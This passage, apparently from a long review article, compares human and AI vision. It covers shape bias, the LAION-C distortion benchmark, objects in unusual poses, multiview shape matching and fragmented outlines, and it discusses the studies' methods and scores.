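The generative models were the first whose shape bias fell within the range of individual human observers. But a high shape bias does not make a model accurate. Using one prompt phrasing instead of 80 raised CLIP's shape bias by 23 points but lowered its OOD accuracy by 16 points.

Part of the problem is that the score is a ratio. Kim and colleagues point out that a model naming the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% scores 80%, the same as a model naming the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%. A model can therefore raise its score just by naming the texture less often.

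The images are also a weak point. When Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to name the shape or the texture in such pictures, agreement was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures (1 is perfect agreement). The 96% for people may therefore come partly from failing to recognize the texture rather than from preferring shape. The texture also fills the background. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) describes a test with the background texture removed. Without being changed, ordinary networks then gained about as much shape bias as networks trained on stylized images show on the standard pictures.

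Shape bias affects the headline OOD accuracy because that average includes the cue-conflict dataset. A model whose answer matches the shape in 50 percentage points more of those images gains about 3 points of OOD accuracy, several times ViT-22B's lead over Noisy Student.

### Where a high shape bias comes from

If generating images led models to use shape as humans do, that would be evidence that the training objective matters. Jaini and colleagues suspected, more narrowly, that the noise in diffusion training leads a model to ignore fine texture. Across 60 models, shape bias correlated with accuracy on blurred images (r = 0.59). They then trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet with diffusion-style noise. Its shape bias rose from 21% to 57%, and to 78% when the test images were also noisy.

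Wolff and colleagues found an even simpler explanation for Imagen. It works on images of 64 by 64 pixels, and shrinking a picture that far removes most of its fine detail. They tested OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, an open version of CLIP trained on LAION's two-billion-image dataset, on images shrunk to the same size and then enlarged again. Its shape bias rose from 60% to 91% without retraining. The lost detail seems to explain most of Imagen's result, but not Stable Diffusion's 93% or Parti's 92%, since those models received images larger than the 224-pixel originals.

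Blurring the images also lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy to the human average. The model scored 78% on the normal test images, six points above people, and 72% with a blur chosen to make its errors agree best with people's. The same blur raised its shape bias to 96%. Wolff and colleagues argue that this blur approximates what the human visual system passes on during a 200-millisecond exposure. If they are right, some of the model's lead may come from fine detail that the observers had no chance to use. The drop doesn't prove this, because blur could also hurt the model by making the images less familiar.

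Two other experiments make it doubtful that a high shape bias requires either a purely generative objective or web-scale data. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* compares eleven networks with the same architecture and training data, which differed only in how much weight training gave to modelling the images and how much to predicting labels. Shape bias peaked at a mixture of the two.

In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-50 with the usual labels on images that changed during training. The images were blurred, low in contrast and weak in colour at first, like a newborn's view, and gradually improved to match the vision of a 25-year-old. With 280,000 images, a fraction of ImageNet, one version reached a shape bias of 94%. Most of the effect came from contrast. In one comparison,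 developing contrast sensitivity alone raised shape bias from 34% to 73%, while developing sharpness alone raised it to 41%.

However, the most shape-biased versions recognized ordinary photographs less well. A milder version trained on 1.5 million images had a shape bias of 70% and was slightly more accurate than the standard network (65% against 63%). Lu and colleagues therefore show that a small dataset can produce human-like shape bias, but this does not establish human-level accuracy on all seventeen datasets.

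### Scores from 2025 and 2026

Few recent large models have a published score on all seventeen datasets. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, recorded the last change to the *modelvshuman* code in April 2025, and its December 2025 copy of the leaderboard still had ViT-22B in first place. The most recent full score for a large model appears to be the 78% that Wolff and colleagues reported in February 2026 for OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, a model released several years earlier. That score is seven points above the original CLIP's but below those of Noisy Student and the best version of ViT-22B. Both CLIP models were tested with 80 phrasings and no fine-tuning on ImageNet.

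Other recent papers use the datasets to compare methods, usually on much smaller models. *Perceptual Inductive Bias Is What You Need Before Contrastive Learning* (2025) reports that a new training method beat its baselines when results were averaged across the seventeen datasets. Xu and colleagues tested CLIP, a related model called BLIP, and a range of older networks. Neither paper's results show how the strongest models of 2026 would perform.

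Published results for chat models that accept images mostly cover only cue conflict. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) gave such models a list of the sixteen categories and asked which best described each picture. Shape bias ranged from 53% to 74%. Many of these models process images with a version of CLIP whose own shape bias is about 60%, and most of them scored higher. When Gavrikov and colleagues asked one model to attend to shape or to texture, its shape bias moved between 49% and 72%, with little change in accuracy. The commercial models in the study, including GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, are now several generations old.

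### What a new score on an old test can show

Reusing the seventeen datasets keeps the images, categories and human responses the same, so a change in score comes from the model or from how the researchers ran it. Failures are also easy to interpret. The generators' trouble with rotation, for example, is a clear weakness regardless of the test's age.

Small gains near the top are harder to interpret. No model is likely to reach 100%, because the average includes distortion levels at which people got as few as a fifth of the images right, and some of those images may not contain enough information to identify what they show. Nobody knows the highest achievable score, and two models close to it could differ substantially in ability and still score within a point of each other. Once a model is more accurate than people, further gains can't close the gap, and they may come from cues that people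 don't use at all, as Wolff and colleagues expect of any model with superhuman accuracy.

A model can also score higher because its training data included similar distortions. Li and colleagues found that ImageNet-C, an older set of common corruptions, is closer to LAION's images than the new distortions they designed are. The same may be true of the blur, noise and low contrast in the seventeen datasets. Google trained ViT-22B on a private collection, so outsiders can't check how many similarly distorted images it contains.

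Wolff and colleagues note that the photographs underneath the distortions come from ImageNet's training set, so every model fine-tuned on ImageNet, including ViT-22B and Noisy Student, was probably trained on many of the clean originals with their labels. The older networks had the same advantage and still did badly, so it is not enough by itself, but a much larger network might memorize the originals better. OpenCLIP's 78% suggests that a model can beat the observers without this fine-tuning, although its web training images may include copies of the same photographs.

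## A test with distortions invented to be absent from the web

Models trained on web images may do well on blurred or noisy pictures because they have already seen many of them. Li and colleagues tried to rule this out with LAION-C, a test set built from six distortions designed to be rare even among billions of web images. The best models still outscored people by a wide margin overall, but most of that margin came from three of the six distortions. On the other three, the best models and the best human observers performed about equally well.

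### The objection to older tests

LAION-C's predecessor is ImageNet-C, a test set from 2019 that applies fifteen common distortions to ImageNet photographs. They include several kinds of noise and blur, weather effects such as fog and snow, and digital damage such as JPEG compression. These distortions were new to networks trained only on ImageNet's mostly clean photographs. Li and colleagues searched LAION-400M, one of the public LAION collections, for the names of the distortions and related terms, and easily found web images with similar noise, blur, fog and compression.

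The search shows that these distortions occur in web data, but not how common they are or how much a model gains from seeing them. The gain may be smaller than the objection suggests. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a zero-shot CLIP model averaged only 25.7% across ImageNet-C's fifteen distortions, and scored 13.0% on one type of noise. It scored 33.5% on JPEG compression, which must be one of the most common flaws in web pictures, so exposure is clearly not enough to make a model good at a distortion.

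The objection holds even if familiarity explains only part of the improvement on older tests, because nobody knows how much to subtract from a score. Li and colleagues therefore wanted a test on which familiarity should add little or nothing to scores, and which could also distinguish between strong models. Across nine models pretrained on LAION's two-billion-image dataset, scores had a standard deviation of about 27 points on their test, LAION-C, compared with about 10 points on other common OOD datasets.

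### Six distortions at five strengths

| Distortion | What a program does to the photograph | Level 1 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each square tile with a small photograph of similar average colour | Tiles 4 pixels wide | Tiles 28 pixels wide |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture in short, slightly tilted strokes, each in the average colour of its area | 224 columns, strokes 1 pixel high | 60 columns, strokes 8 pixels high |
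| Glitched | Slides rectangular regions sideways and moves the colour channels apart | 4 regions, shifted by 8% of the width | 20 regions, shifted by 200% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Makes the cells of a 14 by 14 grid lighter and darker in turn | Brightness changes by 50 (of 255) | Changes by 150 to 255 |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the picture with squares, circles, stars and other figures | 150 shapes, 62% of the object hidden | 1,000 shapes, 93% hidden |
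| Stickers | Pastes 16-pixel patches of other photographs at random positions | 100 patches, 66% of the object hidden | 1,200 patches, 92% hidden |

(Li and colleagues describe the mosaic numbers both as tile sizes and as tiles per side. Only tile sizes fit a test that gets harder, since larger tiles lose more of the picture.)

Each distortion targets something that recognition might depend on. To recognize an image despite a mosaic or a layer of stickers, an observer has to take in the whole picture and ignore what the small pieces show. Vertical lines and glitches destroy texture, which many networks rely on. Geometric shapes require amodal completion, the ability to perceive a partly hidden object as whole, which even infants have. The checkerboard tests whether an observer can adjust to different lighting in different parts of a scene.

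The photographs come from ImageNet's validation set, which researchers hold back from training. A model fine-tuned on ImageNet should therefore not have trained on the clean originals, whereas it probably had trained on those behind the seventeen older datasets. Li and colleagues removed pictures that showed objects from two categories or needed specific cultural knowledge. Each of the sixteen categories, such as fish, snake, fruit, ball, musical instrument and tool, has 273 photographs. Applying six distortions at five levels to each photograph gives 131,040 test images.

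Li and colleagues began with a larger pool of distortions, found that current models handled the simpler ones well, and chose harder ones for LAION-C. The benchmark is therefore probably more difficult for models than a random sample of new distortions would be. The researchers also set the distortion levels so that, at the strongest, either people or a mid-sized vision transformer (ViT-B) would be guessing. Average accuracy depends on where they put the levels in between, so a ten-point lead for people or models on LAION-C would not necessarily appear on another test.

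### How unfamiliar the distortions are

Li and colleagues give three arguments that LAION-C is further from web data than ImageNet-C is. One is the search described above, which is evidence against ImageNet-C, but they don't report a matching search that found no mosaics or glitches. Photographic mosaics and glitch art are established genres online, and the glitch distortion follows a publicly available program. It would be surprising if LAION contained neither, although the versions in LAION-C are probably harsher than most of what people post.

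They also tested the same models on ImageNet-C and LAION-C, with sixteen categories in each. Scores on ImageNet-C levelled off near the top, while scores on LAION-C were often much lower and varied widely. A model should do well on the kinds of pictures it learned from, so LAION-C, the harder test, is probably less familiar to the models.

A test can also be hard because its distortions destroy more of the picture. In *Back to Source*, Yang, Chen and Huang (2026) tested a vision transformer trained only on ImageNet, so neither set of distortions should have been familiar to it from web data. It scored 49.8% on ImageNet-C at the strongest level and 16.2% on LAION-C at the middle level. Web images that the model never saw can't explain this difference, so LAION-C must be harder for other reasons too.

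The remaining argument is a measurement, and it doesn't depend on accuracy. Li and colleagues passed images from each collection through a CLIP-trained vision transformer, which turns every image into a vector of features. They then calculated the Fréchet inception distance (FID) between collections. FID summarises each collection by the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of its vectors and compares the two summaries:

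$$\text{FID}=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right).$$

The distance is zero when both collections have the same mean and covariance. It was about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C, and about 70 between LAION and LAION-C.

This is the best of the three arguments, but it supports only a limited claim. FID compares collections as a whole, so LAION could contain a million mosaics among its two billion images without noticeably changing its mean. Some of the distance must also reflect subject matter, since LAION-C contains only sixteen kinds of object and the web contains far more. The measurement is stronger evidence for Li and colleagues' conclusion, that LAION-C is less familiar than ImageNet-C, than for the claim that models have never seen its distortions.

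The two tests nevertheless rank models similarly. Across 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation between ImageNet-C and LAION-C scores (Kendall's $\tau$) was 0.66, which means that about 83% of model pairs were in the same order on both tests. This suggests that ImageNet-C scores measure more than familiarity with blur and noise, since they also help predict which models do best on mosaics and stickers. However, larger and better-trained models tend to do better on every test, so some agreement would appear in any case.

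### Nineteen observers with time to look

Li and colleagues recruited twenty university students with normal or corrected vision and excluded one who reported extreme tiredness. The remaining nineteen each sat in a dark cabin with their head on a chin rest, 65 cm from the screen. In each trial, they saw an image for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to click on one of sixteen icons. After two practice blocks, each person classified 600 images, which gives 11,400 responses.

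The viewing time was more than twelve times the 200 milliseconds of the 2021 experiment. Observers could move their eyes, look again and think about the image, so it is much harder to attribute worse human performance to limited viewing time. They still couldn't do everything people do outside a laboratory. For example, stepping back makes a mosaic easier to read, but the chin rest prevented that.

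Practice with the test distortions might also have helped people unfairly. To avoid this, the warm-up used different distortions, but the main experiment showed 300 images in a row with the same type of distortion, so observers had a chance to get used to it.

Each person saw only two of the six distortions, so on average just over six people contributed to each human score. The "best human observer", whose accuracy Li and colleagues report alongside the average, is therefore a composite of the top scorer on each distortion rather than one person. Choosing the top scorer also favors people who were lucky. With 300 images per distortion, the standard error of one observer's score is about 2.9 percentage points, so the luckiest of six equally able observers would score about 3.7 points above the group average. The actual difference between the best and average observer was 8.2 points, and a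 fair part of it may be chance. The average is the better estimate of what people can do, while the composite is a stricter standard for models.

### Where the models' lead comes from

Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models, including older ones trained on ImageNet, and averaged class probabilities as in the 2021 comparison. EVA-G and EVA02-L, two large vision transformers, did best. Two chat models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, classified a subset of 48,000 images. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five levels.

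| Distortion | Average person | Best person | EVA-G | EVA02-L | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 48.8 | 53.6 | 42.8 | 34.9 |
| Vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 53.6 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 37.0 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 70.8 | 78.2 | 65.1 | 46.2 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 97.2 | 93.6 | 80.1 | 84.4 |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 76.4 | 54.2 | 60.9 |
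| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 40.6 | 36.5 | 38.1 |
| **All six** | **47.0** | **55.2** | **67.5** | **66.8** | **54.1** | **50.2** |

EVA-G leads the average person by 20.5 points, and about 94% of that lead comes from the checkerboard, geometric shapes and stickers, compared with 79% for EVA02-L. On mosaics, vertical lines and glitches combined, the average person scored 55.1% and the best person 64.0%, while EVA-G scored 57.7% and EVA02-L 63.3%. At the strongest level of vertical lines, the best human observer beat every model.

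Summaries of LAION-C can therefore sound quite different depending on which distortions the writer has in mind. The abstract describes the best models as "matching or outperforming the best human observers". In their summary for general readers, Li and colleagues write more cautiously that models are "approaching or even beating human-level performance". Both descriptions fit the table. EVA02-L would have roughly tied with the best human observers if the test had included only distortions like mosaics and glitches, and would have beaten them by a wide margin if it had included only occlusions and lighting changes.

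The two chat models beat the average person overall, but neither beat the composite best observer. Gemini 1.5 Pro was behind the average person on mosaics, vertical lines and glitches, by 25 points on glitches. GPT-4o was behind on mosaics and glitches. These scores also depend on how the experimenters ask the question. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, 2026) traces conflicting results for such models to flaws in testing, such as discarding answers outside the permitted list or offering wrong answers that are too easy to rule out. The order of the images also affected accuracy. Li and colleagues gave the models a fixed list of categories with examples of each, and asked for a one-word answer.

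Networks trained only on ImageNet still lag behind people. Six such CNNs scored between 19.2% and 33.2% overall, well below the average person. All six were also far behind people on mosaics and glitches, so LAION-C does not simply favor machines.

Newer models trained on more images did not reliably score higher. A vision transformer pretrained with CLIP's method on two billion LAION images reached 57.3%, while a smaller one that started from OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on 400 million images, reached 57.8%. EVA-G and EVA02-L scored higher than both after pretraining on about 30 million and 38 million images. But they learned to predict features computed by CLIP-type models, so they also benefited indirectly from the much larger collections used to train those models.

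### Scraps of background

At the strongest level, stickers hide about 92% of the object. Li and colleagues suggest that some models get the answer from the background that remains visible. The stickers land at random, so they cover the background as thoroughly as the object, but a small piece of background may be more informative than an equally small piece of the object. A few patches of open water suggest a boat or a fish, while a few patches of grey metal could belong to a car, a tool or a clock. Even a weak hint can raise accuracy a lot. Random guessing among sixteen categories gives 6.25%, while guessing among the three that best fit the background would give 33% if one of them is always right.

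LAION-C distorts the pixels of ImageNet photographs but keeps each object in its usual surroundings. A model that has learned which surroundings go with which object can therefore still use that knowledge, even though the distortion is new. This would be the same kind of shortcut as recognising cows by the grass they stand on. ObjectNet, by contrast, deliberately varies backgrounds.

Li and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, and their experiment can't confirm it. A further experiment could test it by putting the same objects in front of unrelated backgrounds before adding the stickers. If the models' lead then disappeared, it probably came from background cues. People also use context, so a drop in model accuracy would mean little unless human observers saw the same new images.

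Without such a test, the scores on stickers and geometric shapes don't establish that models see hidden objects better than people do.

The chat models seem to have had a different problem, which was that they focused on the pieces of an image and missed the whole. Li and colleagues asked them to explain some of their answers. Given a fruit rendered as a mosaic, GPT-4o answered "butterfly" and explained that many of the small pictures contained butterflies. Its explanations for mistakes on stickers usually also cited what the stickers showed. These explanations fit the idea that it focused on the pieces, but they don't prove how it reached its answers.

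People did much worse than the best models on the luminance checkerboard, and background cues can't easily explain why, because the checkerboard covers nothing up. Li and colleagues suggest that vision transformers benefit from processing an image in patches, since they can extract information from light and dark regions separately. Their scores only partly support this. ConvNeXt-XXL, a CNN pretrained on LAION, scored 77.4%, 14 points more than the best person. Exact alignment between patches and the checkerboard's cells also doesn't seem to explain the highest scores. Transformers that cut a 224-pixel image into 16-pixel patches, which coincide exactly with the cells, scored between 68% and 71%, compared with 98.6% for a large transformer with 14-pixel patches.

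A simpler explanation may be that the checkerboard removes little information at most levels. Adding the same brightness to every pixel in a cell preserves the differences between those pixels, unless they reach pure black or white. So edges and textures inside a cell remain, and a network can use them even when the picture looks chaotic to a person.

### Training on masked images

EVA-G and EVA02-L learned through masked image modelling, in which some patches of an image are hidden and the network learns to predict their features from the rest. Stickers and geometric shapes also hide parts of an image, so Li and colleagues suggest that this training may have prepared the models for occlusion. BEiT-v2 models learned in a similar way, which allows a rough comparison.

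| Model | Masked pretraining | Stickers | Geometric shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | Yes | 53.4% | 81.0% |
| BEiT-v2-L | Yes | 43.8% | 11.8% |
| EVA02-L | Yes | 40.6% | 76.4% |
| BEiT-v2-B | Yes | 34.6% | 11.4% |
| *Average person* | | *29.1%* | *34.3%* |
| ViT-H, pretrained on LAION | No | 24.6% | 64.4% |
| ViT-L, pretrained by OpenAI | No | 22.4% | 55.4% |
| ConvNeXt-XXL, pretrained on LAION | No | 20.8% | 52.2% |

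The sticker scores fit the explanation well. All four models with masked pretraining beat the average person, while the three large models pretrained with CLIP's method did not, despite learning from hundreds of millions or billions of images. On this distortion, the training task seems to have mattered more than the number of training images.

The results on geometric shapes don't fit the pattern. The CLIP-pretrained models did well without masked training, while the two BEiT-v2 models, which had it, scored lowest of the eighteen models with published results. If learning to fill in gaps prepared a network for occlusion in general, it should have helped here too. Li and colleagues don't explain the difference. Masked training may help only with certain kinds of covering, or the EVA models may have done well for another reason, such as their size or larger input images. To find out, researchers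 would have to train otherwise identical networks with and without masking.

### What fine-tuning recovered

Low scores on LAION-C could mean that the distortions leave too little of the picture to recognise. To check, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the ViT-H from the table above on more than 336,000 ImageNet training photographs with LAION-C's distortions added. They then tested it on the LAION-C images, which it had not seen.

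| Distortion | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Best person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% | 58.0% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% | 55.3% |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% | 78.7% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% | 63.4% |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% | 40.4% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% | 35.7% |

Accuracy on undistorted photographs fell only from 99.8% to 99.2%. Most of the distorted images therefore still contain enough information to identify the category, though Li and colleagues think mosaics and stickers may be exceptions at the strongest level. They describe the fine-tuned scores as an upper limit for ordinary models, but also say more careful fine-tuning might raise them, so the true limit remains unknown.

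As in the 2018 noise experiments, a network trained on a distortion far exceeded human accuracy on it. This is not evidence that the model learned to see as people do. Li and colleagues expect that the fine-tuned model relies partly on cues that people would not use. Its score of 93.6% on vertical lines, 38 points above the best person, makes that plausible.

The size of the improvement also helps show whether the distortions were unfamiliar. If pretraining had included many similar images, training on the distortions should have helped less. The gains of 35 points on mosaics and 42 on vertical lines suggest that two billion web images had done little to prepare the model for either. The gain on the checkerboard was below ten points, but the model had started at 88.2% there and had little room to improve.

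### Later use of LAION-C

Published scores for newer models are scarce. Yang and colleagues used LAION-C in April 2026 to study test-time adaptation, in which a model adjusts itself to the unlabelled images it receives during a test. The best method they compared raised their ImageNet-trained transformer's score on LAION-C from 16.2% to 26.3%, and one popular method lowered it to below 1%. Their model chose among ImageNet's classes, so these figures cannot be compared with the sixteen-category scores above.

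No leading chat model from 2026 appears to have a published LAION-C score, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are now several generations old. Future scores will also need more careful interpretation than the original ones, because Li and colleagues have published the images and the code that creates the distortions. They ask others to train on this material only for analysis, but similar images could still end up in a company's training data. The fine-tuning experiment gives an idea of how much a score could then rise without the model getting any better at handling distortions it has never seen.

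## Two shifts tested in isolation: unusual poses and fragmented outlines

LAION-C changes the pixels of a photograph but not the object in it, so a chair covered with stickers is usually still upright. Two other experiments each changed one property that LAION-C leaves alone. One put objects in unusual poses, and the other broke their outlines into fragments. Both also showed every object in its normal form, so a drop in accuracy should come from that one change. People clearly outperformed most models in both experiments, but two chat models came close, Gemini 1.5 on poses and GPT-4o on fragments.

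### Objects in unusual poses

In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) tested people and AI models on 147 computer-rendered images of 51 objects, such as a canoe, a corkscrew and a backpack. They took a 3D model of each object from a public online library and rendered it upright and in 180 random orientations. The images had no background, so there was no water around the canoe to help identify it.

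Noisy Student, the most accurate model in the 2021 comparison, then labelled every rotated view. For each object, Ollikka and colleagues kept the upright view, one rotated view that Noisy Student labelled correctly and one that it mislabelled. It labelled all 180 views of six objects correctly, so the test has 51 upright images, 51 correctly labelled rotated images and 45 mislabelled ones.

Each image came with two labels to choose from, the correct one and a wrong one that Noisy Student had ranked highly. For a stretcher seen from an odd angle, the wrong label was "matchstick".

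The 24 observers were students in Finland, aged 19 to 54. Each saw any given object in only one pose. Half of them saw each image for 40 milliseconds and half for 150 milliseconds. Half a second of flickering coloured noise followed, and then the two labels appeared. The observers later saw the same images with no time limit and took two seconds on average to answer.

Ollikka and colleagues gave the same choices to five image-only networks and seven vision-language models. One image-only network, SWAG, had trained on 3.6 billion Instagram photographs with hashtags. The vision-language models were SigLIP (a successor to CLIP) and six chat models.

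Guessing gives 50% on a two-way choice, so a score of 70% is worse than it sounds. Suppose an observer knows the answer for a share $k$ of the images and flips a coin for the rest. Accuracy is then

$$p = k + \frac{1-k}{2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = 2p-1.$$

The last column of the table gives $k$ for the rotated images. It is only a rough guide, because the wrong labels were ones a network was likely to predict.

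| Observer or model | Upright | Rotated | Share known ($k$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% | 98% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% | 95% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% | 93% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% | 70% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% | 68% |
| GPT-4 (vision preview) | 100% | 79.7% | 59% |
| SWAG, best vision-only network | 100% | 70.1% | 40% |
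| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% | 40% |
| Average of five vision-only networks | 99.6% | 67.1% | 34% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% | 25% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% | below 0 |

(A chat model that answered with anything other than the two labels got no credit, which is one way to end up below chance.)

With enough time, people recognized rotated objects as well as upright ones, but the vision-only networks lost more than 30 points on the rotated objects. The same five networks scored between 91% and 100% when Ollikka and colleagues turned the objects by only ten degrees, so the drop was not due to the images being computer graphics.

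SWAG, trained on 3.6 billion images, scored just three points above the average of the five. With 96 rotated images, the standard error of a score near 70% is about 4.7 points, so the lead may be due to chance. Ollikka and colleagues conclude that training set size made no difference to the vision-only networks. But SWAG was the only one of the five trained on more than about 14 million images, and one network is weak evidence. *Progress and Limitations of Deep Networks to Recognize Objects in Unusual Poses* (Abbas and Deny, 2023), however, tested 37 networks and found that those trained on very large datasets did substantially better than the others. On average, accuracy fell by 29.5% when objects were in unusual poses. Noisy Student had the smallest drop, at 14.5%. More data seems to help with unusual poses, but it had not brought any vision-only network up to the human level.

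### What people gain from a longer look

People also struggled with rotated objects when they saw them for only 40 milliseconds, doing no better than SWAG. At 150 milliseconds, they were 18 points ahead of it. They recognized 90% of upright objects even at 40 milliseconds.

In the 2021 comparison, observers saw each image for 200 milliseconds, and the best models beat them on rotated photographs. Ollikka's observers scored 10.5 points higher on rotated objects with unlimited viewing than at 150 milliseconds, so the time limit may also have lowered the 2021 observers' scores. The limit can't fully explain the models' lead, though, because people in the newer experiment beat every vision-only network even at 150 milliseconds.

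The kind of rotation probably matters more. In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues rotated the whole photograph by quarter turns, which keeps every visible part of the object in view. Turning an object in depth can hide the face of a watch or point a corkscrew straight at the viewer. Ollikka and colleagues report that networks trained on rotated copies of photographs, in an earlier study by Abbas and Deny, coped well with turns in the picture plane but had trouble with turns in depth. Noisy Student was also trained on rotated copies, so its strong 2021 result on rotated photographs is weak evidence of how it would handle a chair lying on its side, seen from above.

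Time may not account for all of the last 10.5 points. In the unlimited condition, the observers had already seen each image once, no noise followed it, and the two labels were on the screen from the start, so observers could check the object against each one. Ollikka and colleagues expect the earlier viewing to have had a negligible effect, since the task was so easy without a time limit. The comparison between 40 and 150 milliseconds isolates the effect of time better, because the two versions differed only in exposure and in who took part.

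How the brain uses the extra time is uncertain. It may simply collect more evidence, since coarse and fine detail reach the visual areas at different speeds. Or it may use feedback, which begins after about 80 milliseconds. The noise pattern probably interrupts this feedback after a 40-millisecond exposure but leaves some of it intact after 150 milliseconds. Eye movements, which let people examine an object part by part, start too late to explain the gain between 40 and 150 milliseconds, but they could explain some of the later gain.

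### Images chosen for a network's mistakes

An obvious objection is that nearly half of the rotated images are in the test because a neural network failed on them. Other networks may share its weaknesses, which would make the test unfair to them. (Noisy Student itself was not among the models compared.)

People outperformed the five vision-only networks even on the 51 rotated images that Noisy Student recognized. People scored nearly 100%, while the networks averaged 80.0% and the best of them, SWAG, scored 82%. If networks share weaknesses, these images should be unusually easy for them, so the selection of images does not fully explain the human lead.

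The selection does exaggerate its size. The five networks averaged 54.2% on the images that Noisy Student got wrong, barely better than guessing, and those images count for half of the overall score. In random poses, Noisy Student fails only about 14.5% of the time. Weighting the two groups accordingly gives a vision-only average of

$$0.855\times 80.0\% + 0.145\times 54.2\% \approx 76\%,$$

compared with the reported 67.1%. The same calculation raises SWAG to about 79%. People did about equally well on both groups, so they would stay near 99%. On randomly chosen poses, the best vision-only network would then trail people by about 20 points instead of 29. Some unfairness may remain even so, because all the wrong labels came from Noisy Student's guesses.

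### Chat models and rotated objects

Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7% on the rotated images, about one image short of the human average. Gemini 1.5 Pro did nearly as well. Small differences between chat models mean little here, since they depend on the wording of the prompt. On the images that Noisy Student got wrong, a different prompt lowered Gemini's score from 95% to 91% and raised GPT-4o's from 76% to 78%.

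It is unclear why Gemini did so much better than the rest. Chat models receive the two labels along with the image and might be able to check each label against it, as people can, but this doesn't explain Gemini's lead over GPT-4o and Claude, which had the same opportunity. Gemini may have trained on more images, or more pictures of rotated objects. It may also have trained on pictures of these very objects, because the 3D models were available online. Google has published too little about Gemini's training data for outsiders to tell.

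All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody appears to have published a rerun with models from 2025 or 2026. Newer tests measure how well models judge rotation itself rather than how well they recognize rotated objects. In *RotBench* (2025), models had to say how far a photograph had been turned. GPT-4.1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro identified upside-down photographs more than 70% of the time but did not reliably identify quarter turns. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) tested nine open models on pairs of views. On average, they were 84.2% accurate at telling whether an object had rotated. When judging the rotation against a 90-degree threshold, they scored 37.1%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing, while people scored 93.3%. Commercial models did better overall but had the same weakness.

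These results make it less likely that the models recognize rotated objects by working out the rotation and undoing it, which is one long-standing theory of how people do it. But a model could fail both tests and still recognize an overturned chair, just as people can name an object without knowing its exact angle.

### Matching an object across viewpoints

A model that names an object correctly may only have learned to associate certain views with certain words. Bonnen, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Multiview Object Consistency in Humans and Image Models*, used tasks that didn't involve names. In the main task, people had up to ten seconds to pick the odd one out of three images, two showing the same object from different viewpoints and one showing a different object. The objects included chairs, cars and abstract shapes generated by a program. More than 500 people completed 35,000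 trials across the study.

Bonnen and colleagues rescaled the scores so that guessing gives 0% and perfect performance gives 100%. People scored 78%, while the best model, the largest version of DINOv2, scored 44%. On a plain three-way choice, this would mean about 85% and 63% correct. DINOv2 is a family of vision transformers trained without labels on 142 million images. Its largest version has thirteen times as many parameters as the smallest one tested, but scored only 11 points higher. Three versions of CLIP scored between 23% and 33%. As in the pose experiment, time seemed to matter, since people took longer on the trials that models tended to get wrong.

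Two years later, a model trained in a different way reached the human score. Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, tested VGGT, a transformer that learns from sets of pictures taken from different places in the same scene. Its training objective is to predict where the camera was and how far away each point is, along with how certain it is of each distance. The test uses that certainty in three steps:

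1. Run VGGT on every pair of images in a trial.
2. Average its certainty over the pixels of each pair.
3. Choose the image whose pairs have the lowest certainty.

This works because two views of one object contain many matching points, while views of different objects do not. VGGT scored 83.0% and people 78.9% on the same rescaled measure, a difference that could easily be due to chance. DINOv2-Large scored 28.5%.

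VGGT takes the features computed by DINOv2-Large as its input, so much of the necessary information was probably already in them. VGGT adds further training, with different data and a different objective, and it processes two images together, while DINOv2 turns each into a separate list of numbers. The comparison can't show which of these changes mattered most. Three other models trained on multiple views performed worse than people, so that kind of training is not sufficient by itself. Because VGGT doesn't name objects, its score shows that a model can match people at telling when two views belong to the same shape, but not that it would recognize a canoe standing on end.

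### Outlines broken into fragments

People can often recognize a drawing with most of its lines erased. The ability to join separate pieces into a continuous outline is called contour integration. It is useful in ordinary scenes because objects often hide parts of one another.

Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025), in *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, tested recognition of fragmented outlines with photographs of 48 objects on plain backgrounds, four in each of twelve categories such as banana, boot, lamp and sewing machine. A program found the edges in each photograph and placed small marks along them. The marks were either dots, called phosphenes in the paper, or short line segments that followed the direction of the edge. The number of marks varied across nine levels, from as many as would fit without overlapping down to 12% of that number.

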